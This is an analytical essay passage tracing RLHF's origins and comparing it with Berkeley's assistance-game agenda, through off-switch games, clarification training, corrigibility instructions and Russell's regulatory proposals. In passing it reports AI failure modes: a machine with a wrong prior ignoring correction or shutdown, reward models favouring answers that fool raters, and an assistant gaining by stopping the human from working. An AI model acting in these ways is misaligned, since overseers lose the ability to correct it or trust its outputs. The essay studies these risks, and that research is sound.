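Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). That team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on tasks where nobody could write down the reward. Often nobody could demonstrate the task either, because a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar shape is hard to steer, but people could still recognise when a robot did a task well, such as a backflip.

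The team showed people two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned a reward function $\hat r$ that would explain the choices, on the assumption that

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\hat r(1)}}{e^{\hat r(1)} + e^{\hat r(2)}},$$

where $\hat r(1)$ is the total predicted reward over the first clip. A clip that scores 2 points higher should win 88 per cent of the time. Meanwhile a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the machine to score well on $\hat r$. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

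Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and others had in 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. The formula goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons, and all of this work is older than the centre.

The 2017 paper cites Russell's work in three places. Christiano and colleagues list an article of his among several expressions of concern about misaligned objectives, and they mention Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning as an option for tasks that people can demonstrate. They also remark that their method could be seen as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. This acknowledgement is generous, but it places the method within a framework after the fact, and no part of the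 algorithm depends on the 2016 paper.

Alan Fern links RLHF to assistance games, because he also led the work on hidden-goal assistance that anticipated the centre's assistance game. It is therefore more accurate to say that the two share an origin than that one came from the other.

By 2022 the acknowledgement had disappeared. Ouyang and colleagues cite neither the 2016 paper nor Ng and Russell. They cite two papers co-written by Pieter Abbeel, one of the centre's founding faculty, but both are about general reinforcement learning techniques. They credit their method to Christiano and colleagues, and to later researchers who had used it to train language models to summarise text or continue it in a given style.

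The case that RLHF descends from the centre's agenda is stronger if it starts from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes the goal of preference learning as finding the hidden human reward function, "as in IRL", but from preferences. Russell helped to found IRL in 2000, so he can reasonably claim some of the credit for the idea behind RLHF. The centre's claim is weaker because it did not open until 2016.

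RLHF also seems to have moved away from the assistance game as it spread. The 2017 system had a crude form of uncertainty about its objective. It trained three reward predictors instead of one, and it asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it should ideally ask whichever question has the highest expected value of information, which is how a machine in an assistance game would choose. (Their cruder rule made some tasks go worse than asking at random.)

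They also found that people had to keep comparing the machine's behavior as it learned. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, a machine playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Ouyang and colleagues relied much less on feedback during reinforcement learning, because most of their comparisons were of outputs from models that had not yet been through it. Their three-step method also doesn't include a step where the model decides what to ask people.

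### Rankings and off switches as the same kind of evidence

Two Berkeley researchers and a Stanford colleague made the best mathematical case for a family connection. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat nearly everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options. If $C$ is the set and $c^*$ the option she picks, then

$$P(c^* \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}.$$

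The function ψ, called the *grounding*, translates each option into something the robot could do, because only robot behaviour has a reward. A larger β means a more reliable person, the reverse of the convention in the off-switch paper. If $C$ contains two clips and β is 1, the formula is the same as the 2017 one.

Other kinds of feedback differ only in $C$ and ψ. In a demonstration, the person implicitly chooses from everything she could have demonstrated, and in a physical correction, from all the ways she could have pushed the robot's arm. With an off switch, she can press it or do nothing. ψ translates pressing it into "the robot stops here and stays still" and doing nothing into "the robot carries on as planned". Pressing the switch is therefore a comparison between two courses of action, like a contractor's ranking of two answers.

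In the example of the box of old papers, the robot again starts out 80 per cent sure that the papers are junk (clearing them is worth +10) rather than important (clearing them is worth −20). With β at 0.1, the owner presses the switch 27 per cent of the time if the papers are junk and 88 per cent of the time if they are important. After one press, the robot should raise the probability that they are important from 20 to 45 per cent. It should stop, and also use what it has learned the next time it sees a similar box.

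An engineer who fits a reward model to rankings is doing one part of what the centre recommended, which is to treat human behaviour as evidence of a hidden reward. This overlap in function can't show that the method came from the centre, because Jeon and colleagues wrote three years after Christiano and colleagues and were describing methods that already existed. The formula also covers only how to interpret evidence. A machine could use it perfectly and then act on its best guess without consulting anyone again.

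### What reward learning leaves out

Rohin Shah and nine colleagues, including Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, compared the two ways of acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah later explained the argument on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning.

In *reward learning*, one module estimates what people want and another acts on that estimate. The estimate may be a probability distribution, but the second module can't improve it. In *assistance*, a single module does both jobs and can plan to learn something later. Shah and colleagues proved that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance, with one phase for communication and another for action. RLHF roughly follows this two-phase pattern, since engineers first fit the reward model and then tune the language model to score well on it.

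In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three need the same crust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the three are equally likely, the right pie is worth 12, a wrong one is worth 0, and each hour Alice waits after getting home subtracts 2. She will be home in an hour. The crust takes one hour, and the filling and baking take another.

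| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Hours Alice waits | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then start | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Make the crust, ask, then fill it | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The last plan is the best, but a reward learner cannot form it. The plan requires acting (making the crust) before the learning (asking Alice) has finished. Alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem, because the acting module still can't plan for an answer that will come later.

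The same example shows why such a machine keeps its options open. Suppose the robot could make an almond crust, which would raise the value of a cherry pie to 15 but ruin the other two pies. Before Alice gets home, the almond crust is worth 5 on average, while the plain crust, which suits every filling, is worth 12. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) generalises this to games in which the machine learns the true reward only after a delay. The best policy in these games balances expected reward against the ability to pursue many different rewards later.

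Shah listed two other advantages. First, an assistant asks only questions that could affect its plans. A household robot built only to learn θ has reason to ask Alice what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians landed, because the answers are part of θ. An assistant that doesn't expect Martians can leave the question about them until they land. Second, an assistant can learn from what Alice does during the task. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake a whole pie first and help with the next one.

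All of this describes ideal machines, and Shah acknowledged that computing the ideal behaviour exactly is intractable. He also distinguished how engineers train a system from how it behaves afterwards. Training on human ratings could in principle produce a machine that behaves like an assistant, so the structure of RLHF alone doesn't determine how today's models behave. A coding assistant behaves this way when it writes the parts common to every reading of a request and then asks about the rest.

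According to Laidlaw and colleagues, RLHF gives a model no incentive to stay uncertain about the user's goals and discourages it from asking clarifying questions. This is probably because raters compare single replies. A question looks less helpful than an answer, and the rater never sees the better answer it would have led to.

Even a model that behaves like an assistant may not reason like one. Training constrains what a network does on the training examples, but many different networks would do the same things on them. Some would keep track of several possible goals and narrow them down, while others would have learned that certain phrases usually call for a question. These networks would behave differently only in unfamiliar situations, which matter most for safety.

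### Training a model to ask

Some recent researchers have built the missing incentive directly. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, had one language model play a user and another an assistant. The user gets an ambiguous question and a note of what it is supposed to mean. The assistant sees only the question. It can answer, give several answers for different readings, or ask what the user meant. At the end the assistant's reward is

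$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times (\text{questions asked}) - \beta \times (\text{words in the answer}),$$

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant knows the two prices, α and β, and they change from one conversation to the next.

One of the test questions is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. Suppose the two are equally likely, a wrong answer scores nothing, and covering both teams takes ten extra words. Leaving out the words that every answer needs, the choices are worth:

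| | Guess | Ask first | Answer for both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions cost 20, words cost 1 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Questions cost 20, words cost 6 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Questions cost 60, words cost 6 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The middle row might describe someone listening to a voice assistant while driving. No single habit is best in all three rows, so a rule such as "always ask when unsure" would fail.

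This has the structure of an assistance game. The user knows the intended meaning, θ, but the assistant doesn't, and both are working towards the same result. As in the model by Fern and colleagues, the user's policy is a fixed part of the environment. Asking is worthwhile only when the likely improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of the question, so relevance needs no separate reward. Berant and colleagues themselves motivate the reward with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as giving no more information than necessary.

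They trained the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 on 1,776 general-knowledge questions and on 3,744 questions about financial documents that only the assistant could read. The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the prices, including prices absent from its training, and achieved higher accuracy at lower cost. Strong models that were only given the prices and the goal in their instructions failed to adjust, even when they reasoned step by step first.

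Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, worked on agents that use software tools for customers of a shop or an airline. They trained a separate model to decide when to interrupt with a question. Its reward is the change in the probability it gives to the customer's true goal from before the question to after the answer. The reward is zero if the answer reveals nothing or if the model doesn't ask. Across five different agents, the questions raised the success rate by 3.7 per cent and lengthened the average task by only 0.3 steps.

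They also trained a version of the questioner on scores from a language model that judged how good each question was, which is close to the training on ratings used in RLHF. In these tests the agent completed 15.4 per cent of tasks without any questions, 17.8 per cent with the questioner trained on information gain, and 13.2 per cent with the one trained on scores, which asked more than twice as often as the other. The success rates are low and the airline test had 50 tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the result fits Laidlaw and colleagues' complaint, since a question can look good to a judge without being useful.

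Shah's Martians example shows that a machine rewarded for learning has an incentive to learn irrelevant things. Deng and colleagues largely avoid this problem by measuring only information about the goal of the current task. They derive their method from the statistics of experimental design, and their review of earlier research covers tool use and clarification but not assistance games.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Berant and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
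|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence about the goal | Contractors and the researchers | Contractors | Simulated user | Simulated user |
| Hidden goal of a particular user | No | Contractors guess it | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for learning the goal during the task | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basis for choosing questions | Disagreement between predictors | None | Gain in accuracy against cost | Information about the goal |
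| Real person working alongside the machine | No | No | No | No |

The last row shows the biggest gap. The 2016 paper was about a person who takes part in the task and can decide to teach. The simulated users here answer questions, but they never change their behaviour to make themselves easier to understand.

### Deference by instruction

AI companies also tell their models in plain language how to behave, and some of these instructions closely resemble Russell's ideas. In its first Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI instructed its models to ask instead of guessing when a user's request was significantly unclear. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight for now. Anthropic reasons that a current model may hold mistaken views or flawed values without knowing it.

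This argument rests on Anthropic's uncertainty about whether its own training worked. In the off-switch game, the machine is unsure what the human wants, and it defers because it can learn about her wishes from her decision. Anthropic's concern is much closer to that of Carey, who showed that a machine with a programming error may ignore the human however clearly she states her wishes.

The remedy is different too. In an assistance game, the machine defers without being told to, because deferring is the best way to reach its goal. But it stops deferring once it is sure enough, as the robot with the box of papers does. If training instead makes a model reliably follow an instruction to accept correction, the model will accept it however confident it is, which is roughly what Carey wanted from a hard-coded shutdown button.

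Much then depends on whether training makes the model reliably follow the written instruction, and no theorem guarantees that it will. Berant and colleagues' result is a small warning, since models that could read the penalties for questions and words did not act on them until training rewarded them for doing so. The parallel is loose, because Anthropic uses its constitution in training and does not merely show it to the model. These documents are good evidence that large AI companies now commonly share the centre's concerns, but poor evidence that they have adopted its mechanism.

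### Which names survived

Assistance games are still studied under that name, but only in a small field. The survey *Assistance games, assistive agents* still lists them as a separate research agenda and names Russell and Dragan among the people working on it. That listing would make little sense if the wider field had fully absorbed the idea.

Inverse reinforcement learning has spread further. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) infer a reward from examples of good answers, using eight measurable features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and then train a language model to score well on it. Excluding ties, a three-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate 4,000 examples beat the original model in 79 per cent of comparisons. After further training on the inferred reward, it won 85.8 per cent. Although the title refers to imitating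 humans, GPT-5.1 produced the examples in the main experiments, and another language model judged the results.

Wiliński and colleagues place their work in a tradition that starts with a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Andrew Ng, and they leave assistance games out of their review of related work. They also use the older idea in the way the centre had moved beyond, giving the machine a single score to maximise and no reason to consult anyone. An engineer can at least inspect the score, because each feature has a name.

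### Likeness and inheritance

A critic can accept all these similarities and still deny that the agenda was absorbed. Waiters, builders and doctors all ask people what they want. Anyone trying to make a useful assistant will eventually notice that it should ask before doing something expensive, whether or not they know CHAI's formal work.

A former intern at the centre comes close to this position in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*. The intern argues that by 2022, fitting a reward model to human preferences and training a network against it had become the default, but in a "much cruder form" than the centre had proposed. No person acted alongside the machine, and the method made no allowance for people who are unsure of their own preferences. The intern had worked on this second problem in a project that Hadfield-Menell suggested in 2017. In it, a person has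 to try things to find out whether she likes them, as many people do with durian or coriander, and a robot that ignores this may keep her from finding out.

However, citations are an unreliable record of influence, as the same author's work shows. According to the follow-up post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the published version of that project never mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which had directly inspired it. The author attributes the omission to an overreaction to reviewers. Since a paper from inside the centre could omit its own origins, the gap in Ouyang and colleagues' reference list is only weak evidence that the centre's work did not influence them.

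But that reply shows only that unacknowledged influence is possible. The influence on the intern's paper was admitted, but the 2017 paper on RLHF names other sources. The first post shows at most a similarity between two plans. In the mid-2010s, some researchers imagined inferring human values from a huge record of behaviour, such as the internet, and then training an AI to maximise them. In 2022, some imagined asking a model trained on the internet to predict what people want, and then tuning another model to maximise the prediction. The author thinks the two plans are not far apart, but both have the two-phase structure that the centre's researchers had been arguing against.

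Influence through people is harder to rule out, since several of the centre's graduates now work for the companies that train language models. The clearest case is Shah, who moved to DeepMind. He later said on TalkRL that he did not plan to do more research on the mathematics of assistance, but still thought AI systems should reason in that way. He expected to keep arguing for this at DeepMind, including in the company's own projects.

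## The view that the agenda was outcompeted

Most people who train language models have probably never tried to build an assistance game. A third interpretation of the centre's record is that the idea was sound, but they ignored it because RLHF was cheaper, came at the right moment and gave companies something to sell.

Researchers at the centre make this case themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues say that few people study assistance games as a way of training assistants because researchers had used the games only on "very toy problems" and "largely dismissed" them in complex settings. The earlier experiments they cite had about ten possible goals or fewer, small two-dimensional worlds, and tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. They name two obstacles: planning is intractable when the reward is uncertain, and the machine needs a model of the human. They have an interest in this diagnosis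 because their paper offers a way past both obstacles, but the obstacles are real and RLHF largely avoids them.

### Planning when the goal is hidden

A machine that knows its goal can choose a sequence of actions and carry it out, but one that has to learn the goal along the way must plan what to do after each possible reaction from the person.

Suppose the machine has two actions to choose from at each step and the person can react in two ways. If it knows the goal and can predict her reactions, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible plans for five steps. If it can't predict them, a plan needs one action for the first step, two for the second (one for each reaction), and so on up to sixteen for the fifth. That makes 31 choices and 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) plans. A sixth step raises the number of plans to about nine billion billion.

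Good algorithms never look at most of these plans. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues cite results from 1987 and 2003 for the view that such problems are intractable in general, and Fern and colleagues had proved that hidden-goal assistance is too. But these results concern the worst case. Perfect play in Go on ever larger boards is also intractable in the worst case, yet programs overtook the best human players. Intractability was not a good reason to dismiss the idea, though it was a reason to expect years of work on approximations that someone would have to fund.

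The problem hardly arises in RLHF. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, raters compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message, so training has a horizon of one message. With a horizon of one step, the example above has only two possible plans. The reward model also reduces what the raters want to a single score before tuning starts, so the language model has no hidden goal to discover.

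This shortcut explains the rarity of assistance games in the early 2020s better than it explains their rarity now. Companies now also train models on long, multi-step tasks, so they are willing to pay for harder kinds of reinforcement learning. If assistance games stay rare at these companies, the difficulty of planning will become a less convincing explanation.

### A stand-in for the human

To learn an assistance game, a machine needs somebody to practise with. A million practice games of five minutes each would take a real person about 83,000 hours, or some 42 working years. At the same five minutes each, contractors could rank answers to the 33,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in less than a year and a half of working time. (The five minutes and the million games are invented, but the gap would be large on most assumptions.)

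The practice partner therefore has to be a program, and it has to predict what a person with any given goal would do in response to anything the machine does. A bad prediction can mislead even a machine that reasons perfectly. Suppose a kitchen robot moves two of its owner's cups to a new shelf, one after the other, and initially assigns a 50 per cent probability that he dislikes the change. Under its model of human behaviour, an owner who dislikes the change will put each cup back nine times out of ten. He touches neither cup, so the robot raises the probability that he approves to 99 per cent. But if he is busy or polite, and would put a cup back only one time in ten even when he dislikes the change, the probability should be only 55 per cent.

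Earlier researchers had mostly simulated people with programs that plan or learn to maximize reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such programs can behave very differently from real people, and that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may serve them badly.

RLHF also relies on assumptions about people. Its reward model stands in for the contractors who rate answers, and it can learn to reward answers that fooled them. But it only has to predict how they would rate a finished answer, not how somebody will behave for the rest of a conversation.

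### What RLHF could reuse

In 2017, RLHF was also a method for Atari games and simulated robots. It proved much easier to apply to language models than assistance games were, because it needs only a system that produces outputs and people who can compare them. GPT-3 already wrote fluent text, and Ouyang and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of prompts to make it follow instructions. Making GPT-3 a player in an assistance game would have first required someone to specify the possible goals, decide how likely each one was, and build a simulated user that could hold a conversation.

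Language models have since made all of that easier. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an assistance game in which the moves are chat messages and the possible values of θ come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model plays a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another judges at the end whether the assistant helped to complete it. Berant and colleagues' training with simulated users is a small version of this.

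The argument from timing has some substance, because nobody could have built this game in 2016. The easily obtained model of the human came from the same technology that had already made assistance games look unnecessary.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (2023) describes the "competitive sprint" that followed among technology companies, investors and researchers. From then on, products trained with RLHF had paying customers, whose money could fund more raters and engineers. Deference is harder to sell because users notice its value mainly when the machine would otherwise have done something harmful.

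Competition also discourages waiting. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that if a company head wanted to solve the control problem before releasing the next system, investors would replace him and the race would go on.

These incentives explain why companies chose the method that was ready, but not why university researchers also lost interest. The centre had no chatbot to sell, and the term "assistance games" stops appearing in the titles on its publication list two years before ChatGPT. The technical obstacles and a limited budget are the more likely reasons in the centre's case.

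### Measures of attention

A yearly survey of technical AI safety gives a rough idea of how much attention each method received. Its compilers list the active research agendas, usually with researchers' names and recent papers and sometimes with an estimate of staff numbers. They call the survey shallow, and they spent only about an hour on each entry in the 2024 edition. They group RLHF with similar ways of tuning language models, first as "prosaic alignment" and later as "iterative alignment".

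| Edition | Assistance games | RLHF and similar tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "Value learning" appears within a group on controlling AI | About 1,000 staff |
| 2024 | A heading shared with reward learning | More than 1,000 staff |
| 2025 | Its own entry: 5 papers, no staff estimate | Two entries: 18 papers, no staff estimate |

The staff figures need careful reading because many of the people counted presumably work on improving products. In the 2023 edition, Gavin, one of the compilers, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among those doing the work, and described its resources as a large fraction of the AI industry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) counts the teams that tune models at most of the big laboratories, and calls the category a "non-agenda". This product work would support the argument that assistance games were outcompeted, because it would mean companies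 were paying to improve RLHF.

The paper counts come from Shallow Review, the website for the 2025 edition, which lists 16 tuning papers on changing a model after pretraining and 2 on guiding it during pretraining. The gap between 18 papers on tuning and 5 on assistance games is smaller than one would expect from the difference in staff, probably because companies don't publish most of their tuning work and the compilers leave out much of what they do publish. Assistance games also have fewer papers than some other kinds of safety research. The same table lists 44 papers on sparse coding, a way of finding readable concepts inside a model, and 22 on controlling models that may be working against their developers. Guaranteed-safe AI, the proof-based approach that Russell helped to define, also has 5.

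Russell or Dragan co-wrote four of those five, according to *Assistance games, assistive agents*, which makes the field seem smaller still. The fifth is Madhava Gaikwad's *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*. Only two of the five titles mention assistance, and Gaikwad's is not one of them. The compilers' list is far from complete, but if the idea had many followers outside Berkeley, some of them should have appeared on it.

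The entry for tuning after pretraining lists only four researchers: Adam Gleave, Anca Dragan, Jacob Steinhardt and Rohin Shah. All four are former students, founding faculty or affiliates of the centre. The centre's publication list had begun to shift in the same direction by 2023.

Researchers may neglect an idea because it is bad or because it is expensive to pursue. Low attention is also common in this field. Gavin wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. Assistance games survived, and the 2024 edition lists them among agendas with public results that year rather than in its "graveyard" of inactive ones.

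### Russell's case against the foundation

If Laidlaw and colleagues' diagnosis is right, the remedy could be as easy as training language models with assistance games instead of RLHF. Russell goes further and thinks large neural networks are the wrong foundation for the field, because nobody understands how they work well enough to show that they are safe, whatever their training objective.

He held much of this view before ChatGPT, but its release gave him a far larger audience. The centre's 2023 report includes a selection of 37 articles, interviews and broadcasts by or about him from the previous year or so. Five came out before ChatGPT and 32 in the six months after it. In February 2023, a trade publication summed up his message as "Don't be fooled by ChatGPT". By April he was explaining to reporters why he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

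In February 2026 Russell was still arguing that the field was stuck in an impoverished paradigm whose limits it had hidden by building ever larger models, and that general AI was several major breakthroughs away, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a digest of a podcast interview. This mixes a claim about what language models can do with a claim about whether people can control them. The claim about capability has become harder to defend as the models have improved. The claim about control doesn't depend on it, and becomes more urgent if language models are more capable than he argued.

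Russell had a new example later that year, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives more of his reasoning. Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI's goals in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to think that the only solution was to build machines that are perfectly aligned with us and know exactly what we want, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

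He contrasted this with the laboratory robots for which the standard model had worked well. If a robot can only move around a building, and somebody tells it to go to the lift or fetch a visitor, people can foresee nearly everything it might do. They can't foresee what a system with far more options in the outside world might do, so an incomplete objective becomes dangerous.

The view behind his regret is close to his second principle from 2019, under which a machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer. He has mainly changed his mind about what the term "value alignment" suggests to others. The centre used it as the name of its subject when it opened, but many engineers apparently take it to mean finding the right objective and installing it, which is the standard model again.

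His statement is hard to reconcile with his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, in which he expected a well-designed machine to end up with an objective very close to the right one. If machines can never know exactly what people want, a correctly designed one would always have something to ask about. That would help with the problem of fully updated deference, but only if the machine recognises how much it doesn't know, which Carey's faulty machine does not.

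Russell also co-authored the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, which trains a neural network and proposes training language models the same way. The two positions are compatible if he regards assistance games as an improvement on RLHF that still falls short of proof. But in that case, he does not think the field merely picked the wrong training method.

### From research to regulation

If companies chose RLHF because the market rewarded speed, regulation is one way to change that incentive, and Russell has put more and more of his public effort into it. In the first five months of 2023, he took part in a British Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI, attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street, and met staff of Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate. He also became co-chair of the World Economic Forum's council on the future of AI.

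Russell is now also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In an interview with NDTV about a summit in New Delhi, he said that nearly all the heads of leading AI companies had admitted there was an enormous risk to humanity, and that some had told him privately they wished they could stop. One of them thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because governments would then regulate. At the same summit, in February 2026, Russell told a reporter that it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026).

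His proposals all put the burden of proof on the developer. In a January interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies working towards superintelligence should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. In June he called for a licensing system with minimum safety standards that would apply before companies build and release the most advanced systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). In the October interview, he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and asked for mandatory state certification before release. He compared AI models to passenger aircraft, which nobody may operate without long testing and a safety certificate.

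Certification would need a standard, and Stellar Moments gives an example from Russell's question session with the association. He suggested that the tolerable risk should depend on the harm. A system that impersonates a human once a month might be acceptable, but the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year, or about one in a million over a century. Russell compared this with a 20 per cent probability of extinction, which is 200,000 times the limit over a century.

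It is hard to show that a system meets such a limit. Russell told Handelsblatt that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. In the question session, he apparently accepted that nobody can calculate the risk from language models, because nobody understands how they work. Companies object that they therefore can't comply with any numerical limit, but Russell answers that regulators would not accept this excuse from the builder of a nuclear power station.

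Under a strict version of his rule, a company couldn't release its most capable language models until somebody found a way to measure their risk. Otherwise, it would have to replace them with something easier to analyse. Regulation would then make developers look for a new foundation, which the centre's papers had not done.

The rule wouldn't necessarily favour assistance games, because a large network trained to play one would be just as hard to certify as a network tuned on ratings. It would do more for the centre's other line of work, on systems built from parts with clear meanings and on machine-checkable proofs. His policy work therefore fits poorly with the claim that assistance games in particular deserved to win, though it fits his broader complaint about the foundation.

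### How to test the claim

The explanation that the agenda was outcompeted can excuse any failure. However badly assistance games do, a supporter can answer that the approach never had enough money, computing power or talented engineers. Supporters of any neglected idea can make the same defence, even though most neglected ideas are probably not very good.

Supporters of a struggling research agenda are sometimes right to blame a lack of resources. Most AI researchers thought little of neural networks in the 1990s and early 2000s, and the few who persisted blamed their poor results on slow computers and small datasets. They could not show they were right until they had better computers and more data.

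Suppose somebody is 50 per cent confident that assistance games are sound. She thinks a well-funded trial would succeed 70 per cent of the time if they are sound, and 10 per cent of the time if they aren't. A success should raise her confidence to 88 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 25 per cent. Another ten years without a trial should leave it at roughly 50 per cent.

A fair trial would train two copies of one language model, one with RLHF and one in an assistance game, using the same amount of computing power and human effort. Real users would then work with both on tasks that take many messages and have goals that are hard to state at the outset. If the idea lost mainly for lack of money, its results should keep improving as the budget grows and should hold up with people who behave differently from the simulated users. If the assistance-game copy loses its advantage with real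 users, or if the RLHF copy catches up once it is instructed to ask questions, then lack of money was not the main problem.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant, which helps people build houses in the computer game Minecraft, with one trained only to imitate a human helper, which corresponds to the first of RLHF's three steps. They did not compare it with an assistant trained with full RLHF. They argue that RLHF doesn't transfer easily to Minecraft, because a rater would have to say whether a single step to the left was more useful than a step up. They add that for language models, the imitation step alone can often come close to the results of full RLHF.

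Even if assistance games clearly produced more useful assistants, that would not test Russell's larger claim that they would keep machines under human control. An assistant can be very good at building houses or writing code and still ignore a correction when its prior about what the user wants is wrong. To test the claim, researchers would have to give the assistant a wrong prior on purpose, for example by excluding something the user cares about from the goals it considers possible, and then see whether it still stops when the user tells it to.

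## Whether assistance games can be solved beyond toy problems

The claim that RLHF merely outcompeted the agenda depends on whether assistance games can be solved at a useful size. If they can't, the researchers who ignored the idea were right, and more money would not have helped. Until 2025 there was little sign that larger games could be solved, since those in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant on a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and it was useful to real people.

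### A building game with a hidden blueprint

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of cubic blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. A human and an assistant share the grid, and at every step each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This makes over 20,000 different actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

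The reward parameters θ are the blueprint of a house, which the human can see and the assistant can't. Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the edit distance between the current world and the blueprint, meaning the smallest number of blocks that somebody would have to place or break to turn one into the other. The shared reward is the amount by which this distance falls in a step:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta),$$

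where $s'$ is the next state. A correct placement earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If a block has probability $p$ of being right, placing it is worth $2p - 1$ on average, so it beats doing nothing only when $p$ is above one half. The reward doesn't count the human's effort. A finished house is worth the same number of points whoever builds it, but the discount factor makes early points worth more, so the assistant does better by speeding up the work.

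Some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation the human has outlined, require little knowledge of the blueprint, while others, such as adding the last decorations, require exact knowledge. The blueprints come from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that people built in Minecraft when researchers asked them to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the bigger houses to fit the grid and set some houses aside for testing.

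The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ makes the problem sound harder than it is. It counts possible arrangements of blocks, nearly all of which would look like rubble. Real houses have straight walls and symmetrical roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

### Why the standard algorithm built almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and shifts the policy towards those that turn out better than expected. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden, the assistant built 0 per cent of the house, and its simulated human partner took 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

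An assistant at the start of training places blocks almost at random. If one in ten is right, a placement earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, whereas doing nothing earns 0. The assistant therefore soon learns that placing blocks lowers its reward. Learning which blocks are right takes much longer because the reward is noisy, so it stops building before it has learned to predict the house. The reward includes the human's successes and mistakes as well as the assistant's, a sensible guess often turns out wrong, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

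The team tested 21 versions of PPO. The best one had no memory, received reward only for its own actions, and had an extra training term that encouraged correct placements. It built 7.2 per cent of the house. In a footnote, the team warns that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building and doing it itself.

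### Separating prediction from action

Their alternative, AssistanceZero, predicts what the human wants and then plans using that prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves.

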